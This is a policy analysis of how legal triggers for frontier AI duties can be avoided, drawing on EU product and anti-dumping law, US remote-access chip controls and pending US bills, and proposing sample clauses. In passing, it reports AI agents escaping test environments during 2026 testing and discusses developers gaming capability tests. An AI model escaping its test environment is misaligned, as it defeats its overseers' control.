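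### Goods held in someone else's warehouse

EU product law gives duties to the manufacturer, the importer and the distributor. Online selling let sellers reach European consumers without any of the three being in the Union. A manufacturer in Shenzhen could send phone chargers to a warehouse in Poland, advertise them online and have the warehouse post each order. The warehouse never owned the chargers and did not consider itself a distributor. If a charger caught fire, the authorities might have nobody in the Union to hold responsible.

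Since July 2021, Regulation 2019/1020 has addressed this by requiring someone established in the Union to be responsible for certain compliance tasks for many types of product, including toys and electrical equipment. If the manufacturer is outside the Union and there is no importer or authorised representative, the duty falls on the fulfilment service provider, meaning a business that offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch without owning the goods. The provider must check that the manufacturer has drawn up the required declaration, give documents to the authorities on request and help to deal with dangerous products, but it does not have to test anything.

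In December 2024 the General Product Safety Regulation extended the requirement for a responsible person in the Union to consumer products generally. A seller that posts each parcel from abroad must still name such a person, but if it names nobody, there is no European warehouse operator to take over the responsibility. The European Commission counted about 4.6 billion low-value parcels entering the Union in 2024, roughly nine in ten of them from China. Sellers had good commercial reasons to ship this way, including an exemption from customs duty.

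A cloud marketplace could do the light checks discussed earlier, but they would be harder for it than for a warehouse. The declaration for a toy is a short standard document, whereas a cloud company would struggle to judge whether a developer's summary of training data was adequate. The comparison is even weaker for a repository of downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads a file can pass it on.

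### Chips rented abroad

US export controls on advanced AI chips apply when somebody moves a chip. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to control the "export, re-export, and in-country transfer" of goods, software and technology, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). A seller needs a licence to send Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to send them to premises in other countries if the buyer is headquartered in China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

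Renting chips avoids both rules. A Chinese company can pay an unrelated data centre in Malaysia for time on its chips, send its data there over the internet and receive a trained model in return, while the chips stay where they are. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that for nearly twenty years cloud companies have organised their compliance around the view that selling computing power is not an export. Renting was generally lawful, although Freshfields warns that remote access to controlled technology can itself be an export, and that Americans who support certain activities may need a licence. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips remotely.

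#### The bills

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would add "remote access" as a trigger in the 2018 Act, defined as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. Freshfields reads the definition as also requiring at least negligence as to whether remote access is taking place.

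The bill would authorise the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to write rules, but would not itself ban anything. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, those rules could apply only where use of the item might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. If so, the bill could narrow the gap left by the word "export" without closing it, because some services would fall outside the definition. An earlier version of the bill, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate, and the new one was still pending there in mid-November 2026.

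A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Two House members introduced it in June.

#### The November rule

BIS acted before the Senate did. In its announcement, BIS (2026) gave the aim as ensuring that companies cannot use data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works:

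1. The trigger is still the export, re-export or transfer of a chip.
2. A licence is necessary if the person sending the chip knows that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
3. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
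4. Data centres count together if a network links them so that they work as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's work across linked sites.
5. The control also applies to later re-exports and transfers within a country, including when a data centre changes from a permitted use to a restricted one.

The rule thus regulates renting through the supply of chips. One likely reason is doubt about the agency's powers. In December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said in a statement supporting the Senate bill that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access.

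Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". An operator that bought its chips lawfully and still rents them to the same customers could argue that it has exported and transferred nothing. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's assertions about past arrangements contestable. The operator may still comply to avoid losing future supplies.

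It is too early to know how well the rule works, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The expectation of new limits had already changed behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), citing a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, described companies trying to reserve capacity overseas before the rules tightened. According to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), Nvidia had set a quota of 51% non-Chinese business for partners that rent out its chips. After the rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised it for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

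There were also respectable arguments for renting out chips. It earned money for data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and a provider can cut off a customer more easily than anyone can recall a chip that has reached Shanghai. Developers who prefer API access to downloadable weights make the same point about being able to cut off users.

Renting a chip and calling a model through an API both let the customer use something that stays where it is. But export controls are meant to deny certain customers a product, so the customer's identity matters most. Most release-based AI laws are meant to make developers assess and disclose risks, whoever the customers are. BIS can also pressure data centres because they need a steady supply of new chips, nearly all designed by a few American companies, while no regulator has similar leverage over a company that already has a model's weights.

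### Repairs by courts and repairs by new text

The table sorts the cases by who closed the gap, if anyone did.

| Case | Who acted | How | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cable television | Congress, 1976 | New text, after two rulings in the companies' favour | Whether on-demand services "perform" |
| Aereo | Supreme Court, 2014 | Read the existing text for function | Cloud storage and delayed viewing |
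| Hosted software | Free Software Foundation, 2007 | New licence | Hosting an unmodified program |
| Medical services from abroad | EU legislature, 2017 | New text | Enforcement against foreign providers |
| Gun kits | ATF, 2022; Supreme Court, 2025 | New rule, which the Court upheld by reading the statute for function | Kits that take more work to finish |
| Laboratory-developed tests, US | FDA, 2024; Texas court, 2025 | New rule, which the court struck down | The whole exemption |
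| In-house devices, EU | EU legislature, 2017 | New text with a conditional exemption | How strictly to apply the conditions |
| Compounded drugs | Congress, 2013 | New text with a new category | "Personalised" versions of drugs on sale |
| Foreign goods in EU warehouses | EU legislature, 2019 | New text | Parcels posted from abroad |
| Rented chips | BIS, 2026 | New rule under the existing statute | Existing rentals; the bill in the Senate |

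Only Aereo lost solely because a court interpreted existing statutory language according to its function. In the gun-kit case, the agency first wrote a rule, and the Court held that the statute allowed it. Congress had used broad words in both statutes: "any device or process" in the one applied to Aereo, and "may readily be converted" in the one applied to gun kits. Courts have been less willing to extend statutes that lack such words. The Supreme Court twice ruled for cable companies under the older Copyright Act, and the Texas judge would not read "device" to include a laboratory's service.

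New rules gave clearer answers but often came late. Congress took eight years to reverse the first cable ruling, and it reformed drug compounding law only after dozens of people had died. Most of the new rules covered a single industry, unlike the general anti-circumvention clauses in trade, tax and digital markets law. This made them easier to apply but also gave companies a new boundary to work around, such as the one between modified and unmodified software.

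These precedents help regulators more with API access than with internal use. Both the AI Act and SB 53 already mention use, so a court could apply either to hosted access without an expansive reading. Purely internal use has no outside recipient, and the laboratory cases suggest that a legislature that wants to cover it should do so expressly, as the EU did for hospitals.

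## Choosing the event that starts the duty

Most of the gaps described so far follow from an early choice about which event starts a duty. A drafter can tie the duty to an event in the life of a model, such as the first training run or the first customer, or to a type of company. The following sections compare five options. The sample clauses are invented, and each assumes that the law defines "covered model" elsewhere by a threshold.

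### First access by an outsider

> A developer shall publish a safety report before it first gives any person outside the company access to a covered model, by any means.

This clause covers every form of delivery to an outside recipient, from a download to a preview for one customer. "By any means" rules out the argument that API customers receive only outputs. The clause does not cover internal use, and a sister company might not count as "outside the company".

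The date is easy to establish because a contract or account log normally records it. But outsiders often handle a model before it is ready. Developers hire contractors to rate a model's answers during training, so on a literal reading the report would be due before the model was finished. Outside testers would also have to wait for the report, even though it should include their results.

The drafter therefore needs an exception for training and testing, which brings back the dispute over "primary purpose" in California's SB 53. A narrower exception could cover only people who follow the developer's instructions and keep none of the outputs. That would be easier to check, but it would exclude a bank that wants to test the model on its own software and report the faults it finds.

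### Any operational use

> A developer shall complete a risk assessment before anyone, including the developer, uses a covered model for a purpose other than training or evaluating that model.

California nearly adopted this trigger in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A developer would have had to assess whether such a model could cause critical harm before using it for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law, and before making it available for commercial or public use.

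An operational-use trigger covers internal deployment and every route to outside customers, but not training or testing. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the agents that left their test environments in the summer of 2026, so the model clause would not have required an assessment beforehand.

Small differences in the exception can determine whether using a model for automated AI research triggers the duty. SB 1047 exempted training and evaluation only of the covered model itself, so a developer that used one model to help train its successor would have triggered the duty. New York's repealed 2025 text also exempted the evaluation of other models, so a developer could have used its best model to grade the next one without that use counting as deployment.

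This trigger is less certain than outside access because nothing marks the first use. An engineer who asks a half-trained model to fix a bug in the payroll software has arguably used it operationally, and no regulator would know. The burden also grows with the number of versions. Developers try out several snapshots late in training, and each might need its own assessment unless the law lets one assessment cover a group of similar versions.

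In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions and did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. A drafter could meet part of this objection by listing the internal uses that start the duty, such as running training experiments or working with access to company systems. Using a model for office correspondence would then not start the duty, but the list would need regular updating.

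### Training, planned or begun

> A developer shall notify the regulator at least 30 days before starting a training run that it expects to use more than 10^26 operations.

Developers cannot avoid this clause by changing how they deliver a model, because the duty begins before there is a model to deliver. The notification duty in Article 52 of the EU AI Act works similarly. Its two-week period can start as soon as it becomes known that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk. According to Recital 112, companies plan large training runs and allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet that condition.

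Suppose a developer approves a training run of 2×10^25 FLOP on 1 March, starts it on 1 May and trains at a steady rate for 100 days. The notice is due by 15 March, because the developer knew when it approved the run that the model would pass the 10^25 threshold. If the duty began only when the model actually passed the threshold, around 20 June, the notice would be due on 4 July. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects the provider to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins.

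Early notice is most useful for open weights. According to Recital 112, measures to ensure compliance may be harder to take once a model has been released, so the months before release may be the regulator's only opportunity to act.

However, training only partly triggers the EU rule, because the rule applies to models that a company intends to place on the EU market. The company must therefore give notice early for a model it plans to sell, but may never have to for one it plans to keep to itself. A drafter who wants notice of both should impose the duty on whoever trains the model.

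The Commission's view that a model's lifecycle starts with pre-training has the same limit, because the lifecycle duties apply only to providers. If a developer doesn't decide to release a model until after training it, its duties cover a period when it could reasonably have thought it had none, and it can no longer check the model partway through training. A cautious developer will comply from the start, but one that is certain it will never sell the model has little reason to.

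SB 1047 would have required a developer to protect a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety and security protocol before training began, whether or not the developer planned to sell the model. A US Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have applied even earlier. Its definition of a developer included anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", which could arguably include a company that had only ordered chips. Any ban on unlicensed deployment in the bill would have been narrower, because the bill defined "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, the same test as in AIREA.

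A regulator can't see a training run from outside, so a duty triggered by training works better with a second source of information. A company that sells computing power may know about a large run even if the developer doesn't report it. The official text from the U.S. Congress put models, advanced chips and rented computing infrastructure under the same oversight section.

A small but powerful model distilled from a larger one may fall below the training threshold, and a company that buys a finished model does not train it at all. The burden of a training trigger depends mostly on what the duty requires. A notice takes little time, but waiting for approval could leave expensive chips idle. At this stage, the developer also cannot know what the model will be able to do, so any risk assessment is largely a forecast.

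### A measured capability

> A developer must notify the regulator within seven days if a test shows that a covered model can complete a simulated attack on a corporate network without human help.

Of the five options, starting the duty when a test shows that a model is dangerous is closest to the reason for regulating. The duty applies however the model is delivered, and it covers a small distilled model that turns out to be dangerous while sparing a large model that is not. But it begins only if somebody runs the test. If a bad result brings new duties and no result brings none, a developer has some reason to delay testing or to test without much effort.

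The law therefore also needs a duty to test with its own trigger, such as a date, an amount of training or first use by staff. A capability condition can then determine which models are subject to further duties, but it can't be the only trigger.

The required test result is also hard to word. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, finished the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack in some attempts but not in others. A single success would satisfy "can complete" but probably not "can reliably complete". Scores also depend on the tools, number of attempts and computing power that testers allow, so two honest laboratories could get different results for the same model.

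The EU handles this by combining its capability test for systemic risk with a presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meet it. A company can calculate its training compute without testing the model. In its notification, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risk. The compute threshold sets the date on which the duty starts, and the capability test corrects some misclassifications.

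The government could also prevent convenient testing by doing the tests itself. OpenAI proposed a federal framework along these lines, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises. It would strengthen the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models and measure "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that help to build better ones. The trigger would then depend on CAISI's staff and computing power, and on CAISI knowing that a model exists. A long queue for tests would either delay developers or let them proceed with dangerous models before any duty applied, depending on what the law allowed while they waited.

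### The kind of company

> A company that, with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the past three years shall publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk from all its models, whether or not it releases them.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a law should apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, which could be identified by a measure such as research and development spending. They say that changes in how developers build models can quickly make a compute threshold for individual models obsolete, and that many risks depend on how the whole company behaves, including how it guards its weights and what it lets internal models do. A spending test also spares small firms that work with large models.

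A company cannot lose this status by changing how it delivers a model. Its accounts show whether it is covered. One plan can govern hundreds of experiments without delaying any of them. The main burden is that the law also applies to a big company's harmless models, though a sensible plan would deal with those briefly.

An entity-based law does not cover a cheap but dangerous model from a small laboratory, or a company that buys a powerful model and only runs it. It also does not provide a date for duties that concern a particular model. A public report on a model's abilities must be due at some point, so even an entity-based law has to choose an event that triggers that duty.

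The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how the choice of financial test can undo the benefit. The summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes the higher tiers of companies as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures". The bill measures them over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates, but it requires revenue as well:

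| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would not count as "large", because it would have no revenue. It would not be required to have a risk framework or a yearly audit, even though a company with no sales is the most likely to keep its best model in-house. Dropping the revenue condition would close this gap. The condition does little to protect small firms, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford the paperwork.

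Each tier also applies only to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $20 billion on many smaller models would fall outside all three tiers. The July text therefore combines an entity test with the kind of model threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to replace.

### Duties in stages

A law can combine several of these triggers, for example by starting light duties early and heavy ones at release. California already does this to some extent, as did the Great American AI Act, a House proposal from June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill would have required large developers to publish a framework that covered decisions about internal use, while the transparency report was due only when a developer deployed a model.

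SB 1047 would have required a developer to write its protocol before training, assess the model before using or releasing it, and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of that use or release. The EU's code of practice has more stages. A company that signs the code must have its safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission. It then carries out lighter evaluations at points it has set in advance, for example when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when more people gain access. The full report is due when the model enters the market.

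A drafter can match each duty to what the developer knows at that stage. One possible sequence is:

| Event | Duty | Why the duty can start then |
|---|---|---|
| The developer commits to a run above the threshold | Send the regulator a short notice with the expected compute and a contact | The developer already has the figures |
| Training begins | Secure the weights and keep records of data and tests | Nobody can reliably reconstruct these records later |
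| Staff first use the model for ordinary work | Send a confidential risk summary, then update it at fixed intervals | The developer knows which tools and permissions the model has |
| An outsider first gets access | Send the regulator a full assessment | There is a version with known recipients and safeguards |
| The model becomes generally available or downloadable | Publish the report | Strangers now depend on the model, and nobody can recall a download |

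Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator may not know which internal models to ask about. The early notice helps with this, and a developer could complete it in an hour if it is kept short. But each stage adds a definition for lawyers to dispute, and a developer can stop just before a stage with burdensome requirements. For example, it might keep a model in preview for two years because the public report is due only at general release.

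The FRONTIER Act's July text deals with part of this problem. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, may postpone the public report. It must still send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security no later than the deployment, so officials would learn at once about a restricted release of a model with hacking abilities. The postponement lasts until the first deployment without such obligations, so a model that always stayed confidential might never have a public report. A fixed limit of, say, one year would prevent this, with an extension for models that only the government uses.

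### Three bills in Congress

In December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI before it, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They use different triggers:

| Bill | Main event | Internal use | Who examines the model |
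|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release, which requires approval | No approval duty reported | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Internal or external deployment | Covered, with tests beforehand | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Deployment for the public report; company status for most other duties | Covered by framework, summaries and outside assessments | Independent verification organisations, for very large developers |

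#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.

The definition of release matters more in a licensing law than in a disclosure law like SB 53, because a company that avoids the trigger can supply a model that the regulator might have refused, rather than just avoid publishing one document. If release meant availability to the general public, a preview for fifty companies would need no approval. Defining release as first outside access would cover the preview, but a developer could still use an unapproved model for its own research.

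#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. It has the widest trigger of the three proposals. Government evaluators would test models before internal or external deployment, and models would have to meet government safety standards.

CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs to development. Such limits can only work before or during training, so this part of the draft applies before either kind of deployment.

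The draft will need to define when internal research becomes internal deployment. If a model's first useful task counts, evaluators might have to test many snapshots of the same model. If only wide use inside the company counts, a small team could run a powerful agent for months without a test. First internal deployment and wide use are easy to confuse. For example, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy speaks of companies showing their work before systems "go into wide use", which is later than first internal deployment.

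The sponsors also propose emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The danger itself triggers these powers, rather than an event such as release, so they could apply to a model that nobody has released. They work only if officials learn of the danger in time. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders, but that most other measures would take 18 months to start.

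#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revised bill. The original text, dated 22 July, is a detailed example of staggered triggers, though the revision may differ in its definitions:

- **Before developing, deploying or operating a model.** A large developer must file a statement of who it is and who owns it, or pay $10,000 a day.
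- **On becoming large.** It must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor within 90 days, or one year after the law's enactment if that is later.
- **During internal use.** It must send the regulator a summary of catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. A very large developer must also have a licensed organisation assess those risks, with a report at least every six months.
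- **On deployment.** Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it supplies a new model to a third party.

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model and already has enough revenue to qualify, and its spending passes $1 billion on 10 March. The bill tests a developer's status on the first day of each month, so this one counts as large from 1 April. If the law is more than a year old, the developer's framework is due on 30 June. These dates are easy to calculate, but the developer could do a lot of training in the sixteen weeks between 10 March and 30 June.

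Two provisions of the July text cover internal models and changes of delivery better than California's law does. The first counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it might cover an agent that escapes during a test. The second treats a significant change in how a developer deploys a model as a possible "substantial modification", and gives the release of weights as an example. A developer that moved a model from an API to a download would have to produce a new report if the change required a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

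The definition of a foundation model is a weak point because it includes only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A company is supposed to become a frontier developer when it begins training. But during its first large training run, it could argue that its model has not yet been used in commerce, so the model is not yet a foundation model and the company is not yet a frontier developer. The same argument might exempt an escaped test model from the incident rule. A court could hold that training is itself a commercial use, but a drafter can avoid the dispute by applying the commerce condition only to the company.

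#### Talks in the Senate

A separate group of senators was negotiating a bill in September but had not published a text by the middle of the month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the bill would let the government block the release of unsafe models and would create a duty of care, under which developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Blocking a release would not restrict internal use, but the design duty could apply long before release, unless "product" meant only something that a company offers for sale.

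### The case for release

The best argument for keeping release as the main trigger is that people outside the company can see it. A regulator, a journalist or a competitor can notice that a model is on sale and check for the required report. A trigger based on an event inside the company depends on the company reporting itself, so it burdens honest developers, and dishonest ones may never be discovered.

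Release is also when a regulator has the most power over a developer. An order keeping a product off the market costs its maker money, but it doesn't hurt a company that has no plan to sell. Governments also have a clearer claim to regulate products supplied to their residents than work done elsewhere, and a developer can move a training run more easily than its customers. If the EU applied its heaviest duties to training in Europe, it might encourage developers to train in America instead.

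The risks also change at release, because the users are no longer only employees whom the company has chosen and can monitor. They may be millions of strangers, and some will want to cause harm. A report written at release describes a fixed version with known safeguards, whereas an earlier report may describe a model that no longer exists by the time an official reads it. Starting the duty at release also leaves researchers free to build dangerous models to study them.

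Drafters who prefer release as the trigger can avoid the gaps in a narrow definition. They can define release as "first outside access", which covers APIs, small previews and copies on a customer's servers, and require a report some weeks before a developer puts weights online. They can also regulate internal use through separate, lighter duties without changing what "deploy" means, as SB 53 does.

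The argument for a release trigger is strong as long as developers sell their best models soon after they start using them. If METR's estimate of a two-month lead for internal models is still roughly right, a release trigger delays the main duties by about that long, which may be acceptable in exchange for easier enforcement. But if developers start to keep their best models in-house permanently, as Stix and colleagues think they may, the main duties will never apply to those models.

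## Closing the gaps around the trigger

Even a well-chosen trigger can fail because of the clauses around it. A developer may avoid the law without changing the triggering event, by changing who signs the contract, how many companies share the training or which exemption covers its customers. Supporting clauses can deal with much of this. The sample clauses below are again invented.

### Definitions that name the effect

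> "Release" means any arrangement that lets a person outside the developer's group direct the work of a covered model or obtain a copy of it. Examples include an API, a download, a copy on the customer's servers, and staff who operate the model on a customer's instructions. The examples do not limit the definition.

EU anti-dumping law, which puts extra duties on goods that foreign producers sell in the Union at unfairly low prices, has a similar structure. Article 13 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/1036 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines circumvention mainly by a change in trade that weakens those duties. It then gives a non-exhaustive list of methods, such as slightly modifying the product or sending it through a third country.

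Suppose a developer keeps its best model in-house and opens a consulting business. A client describes the software it wants, the developer's engineers pass the request to the model, and the client receives finished code. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that it has not made the model available to anyone. The sample definition covers the arrangement because the client directs the model's work through the engineers.

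The main risk is naming too broad an effect. If the definition covered everyone who "obtains the model's outputs", a newspaper that printed one AI-written article might count as releasing the model to all its readers. "Direct the work" avoids that result but leaves hard cases, such as a client who orders a market report and doesn't know that a model will write it. Courts also tend to read an open list as covering only things that resemble its examples, so it helps to include at least one example, like the engineers in the sample clause, that isn't a technical channel.

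### A responsible company at every link

> If no other company is the provider of a covered model, the regulator shall treat the company that first offers access to it in the Union as the provider.

The EU's rule for foreign goods in European warehouses works this way, making the warehouse operator responsible only if no one else is. The sample clause would apply the same approach to AI. If a cloud company sold access in the Union to a model whose developer had excluded the Union, the cloud company would become the provider. Under current law, the model may have no provider in that case.

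The clause fails if the cloud company cannot get the training records. A drafter could require developers to supply them to every company they license a model to, but a foreign developer may ignore the requirement. Affiliates should also share liability for any fine, so that a group gains nothing by having a subsidiary with few assets offer access first.

A deeming rule can also save a regulator from proving the same thing repeatedly. The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates large online platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Article 18(3) deems a gatekeeper to have broken the rules systematically if it has received three non-compliance decisions within eight years, which can lead to stronger remedies. An AI law could similarly withdraw the preview exemption from a developer that had misused it three times.

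### Counting related companies, training and releases together

> For every threshold and exemption in this Act, a company and its affiliates count as one company. All training they carry out on a model and its earlier versions counts together, as do all the people to whom they give access to versions of that model.

California's SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but does not expressly combine their compute, so two affiliates that split a model's training, as in the earlier example, may leave it without a frontier developer. The sample clause treats them as one company, which the law covers.

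The last part of the clause deals with linked releases. If a law exempts previews for up to 50 customers, a developer might run four previews of the same model with 40 customers each. Counted together, the previews have 160 customers, which exceeds the limit.

Article 13(1) of the DMA bans companies from splitting their services "in order to circumvent" the size thresholds, so the ban depends on purpose. But under the same article, splitting never prevents the Commission from designating the company as a gatekeeper. The sample clause, by contrast, requires no finding about purpose. This makes it easier to apply, but it also covers groups that divided their work for ordinary reasons.

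Aggregation rules usually fail because of how they define an affiliate. Under a common-control test like SB 53's, two independent laboratories could agree that one will start a training run and the other will finish it, and they still wouldn't be affiliates. A drafter could add companies that act under a shared "agreement or understanding", but a regulator would have to prove that one existed. Without the agreement requirement, the clause would hold a company responsible for training by companies it never coordinated with.

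### Exemptions with limits

> Access is not a release if the developer gives it under a written plan for testing the model, to at most 50 organisations and for at most 90 days. The developer must notify the regulator when access begins and keep records of its use for five years.

Both EU laws limit their exemptions. Under Article 10 of the DMA, the Commission can excuse a gatekeeper from an obligation only for reasons of public health or public security, and must review the exemption at least once a year. When the Commission extended anti-dumping duties on Indonesian stainless steel to steel from Taiwan and Vietnam, it exempted some producers on condition that they presented invoices and mill certificates. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), each certificate had to state whether the steel was originally melted in Indonesia.

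Claude Mythos Preview would have stayed within the sample clause's 90-day limit, because Anthropic launched it in April 2026 and replaced it with Mythos 5 in June. But it would have exceeded the limit on organisations from the start, because it had more than 50 participants. Most of them were doing ordinary security work rather than testing the model. The move to Mythos 5 would also have started a new 90-day period unless the law counted successive previews together.

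Fixed numbers are easy to check but somewhat arbitrary. A developer can stop at 50 organisations, but one of them may be a government department with 100,000 staff. Some useful tests take longer than 90 days, so the regulator should be able to grant extensions. Record-keeping is probably the most valuable condition because it lets an official compare the stated purpose with what people did. But the records might describe unfixed security flaws, so the developer should store them securely and hand them over only if the regulator requests them.

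### Powers to update definitions

> After public consultation, the regulator may add examples to the definition of "release" if they give outsiders substantially the same access as the existing examples. An addition lapses after two years unless the legislature confirms it.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have gone further by letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the legislature removed this power as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this.

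The review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "deploy". The department could therefore recommend a lower compute threshold every year without having to examine whether companies are avoiding the trigger. Similarly, Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold for systemic risk, but the Commission cannot change the definition of "placing on the market".

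Article 12 of the DMA is a compromise between a power to make rules and a duty to give advice. The Commission may extend existing obligations in ways the article lists, for example to other services or other types of data. It must first hold a market investigation and publish its findings within 18 months.

If the developer's consulting business had not been on the list of examples, the sample power would let a regulator add it. Under the DMA's timetable, that could take more than 18 months, while developers can release new versions every few months. A faster procedure would give companies less time to object and could be challenged in the EU, where the treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature. The event that starts a duty is arguably an essential element, so the sample power only lets the regulator add examples with the same effect.

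### General anti-circumvention clauses

A general clause lets an authority act against arrangements that the law's drafters did not foresee. Three existing versions differ in what the authority has to show and what happens once it has shown it.

| | EU Digital Markets Act | EU anti-dumping law | UK general anti-abuse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Behaviour that undermines compliance; for splitting services, an intention to avoid the thresholds | A change in trade that weakens the duty and has no sufficient reason apart from the duty | A tax advantage as a main purpose, and a course of action that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable |
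| Burden of proof | The gatekeeper must demonstrate compliance; the Commission must establish an infringement | The Commission shows the change in trade; companies must then justify it | The tax authority |
| Result | The Commission can prescribe measures and impose fines | The duty applies to the additional imports | The taxpayer loses the advantage and may pay a penalty |

#### The Digital Markets Act

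Article 13(4) of the DMA prohibits any behaviour that undermines effective compliance with a gatekeeper's obligations, whether it is contractual, commercial, technical "or of any other nature". The Commission does not have to prove that the gatekeeper intended to avoid them. The law firm Glade Michel Wirtz points out that Article 12 lets the Commission update the obligations only in listed ways and after an investigation, while Article 13 prohibits circumvention directly.

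Copying Article 13(4) of the DMA into an AI law might not stop developers from avoiding the law's trigger. The article bars gatekeepers from undermining obligations they already have, but a developer that has not triggered a release-based law may have no obligations to undermine. An AI clause would have to cover arrangements that avoid the trigger itself, as Article 13(1) does for the DMA's thresholds.

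The DMA also lets the Commission demand any information it considers necessary to find out whether a company has split its services to avoid the law, if it suspects this has happened (Article 13(2)). An AI regulator with that power could investigate without first proving that the law applied, which would ease the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. The clause has little track record so far, because the first gatekeepers only had to comply from March 2024.

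#### Anti-dumping law

The anti-dumping clause combines effect and justification. The Commission must find all of the following:

1. The pattern of trade has changed.
2. The change comes from a practice that has insufficient cause or economic justification apart from the duty.
3. The imports are harming EU producers or undermining the duty through their price or quantity.
4. There is evidence of dumping.

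Numerical tests also apply to companies that assemble a product from imported parts. Assembly counts as circumvention only if at least 60% of the value of the parts comes from the country subject to the duty. It does not count if it adds more than 25% of the manufacturing cost.

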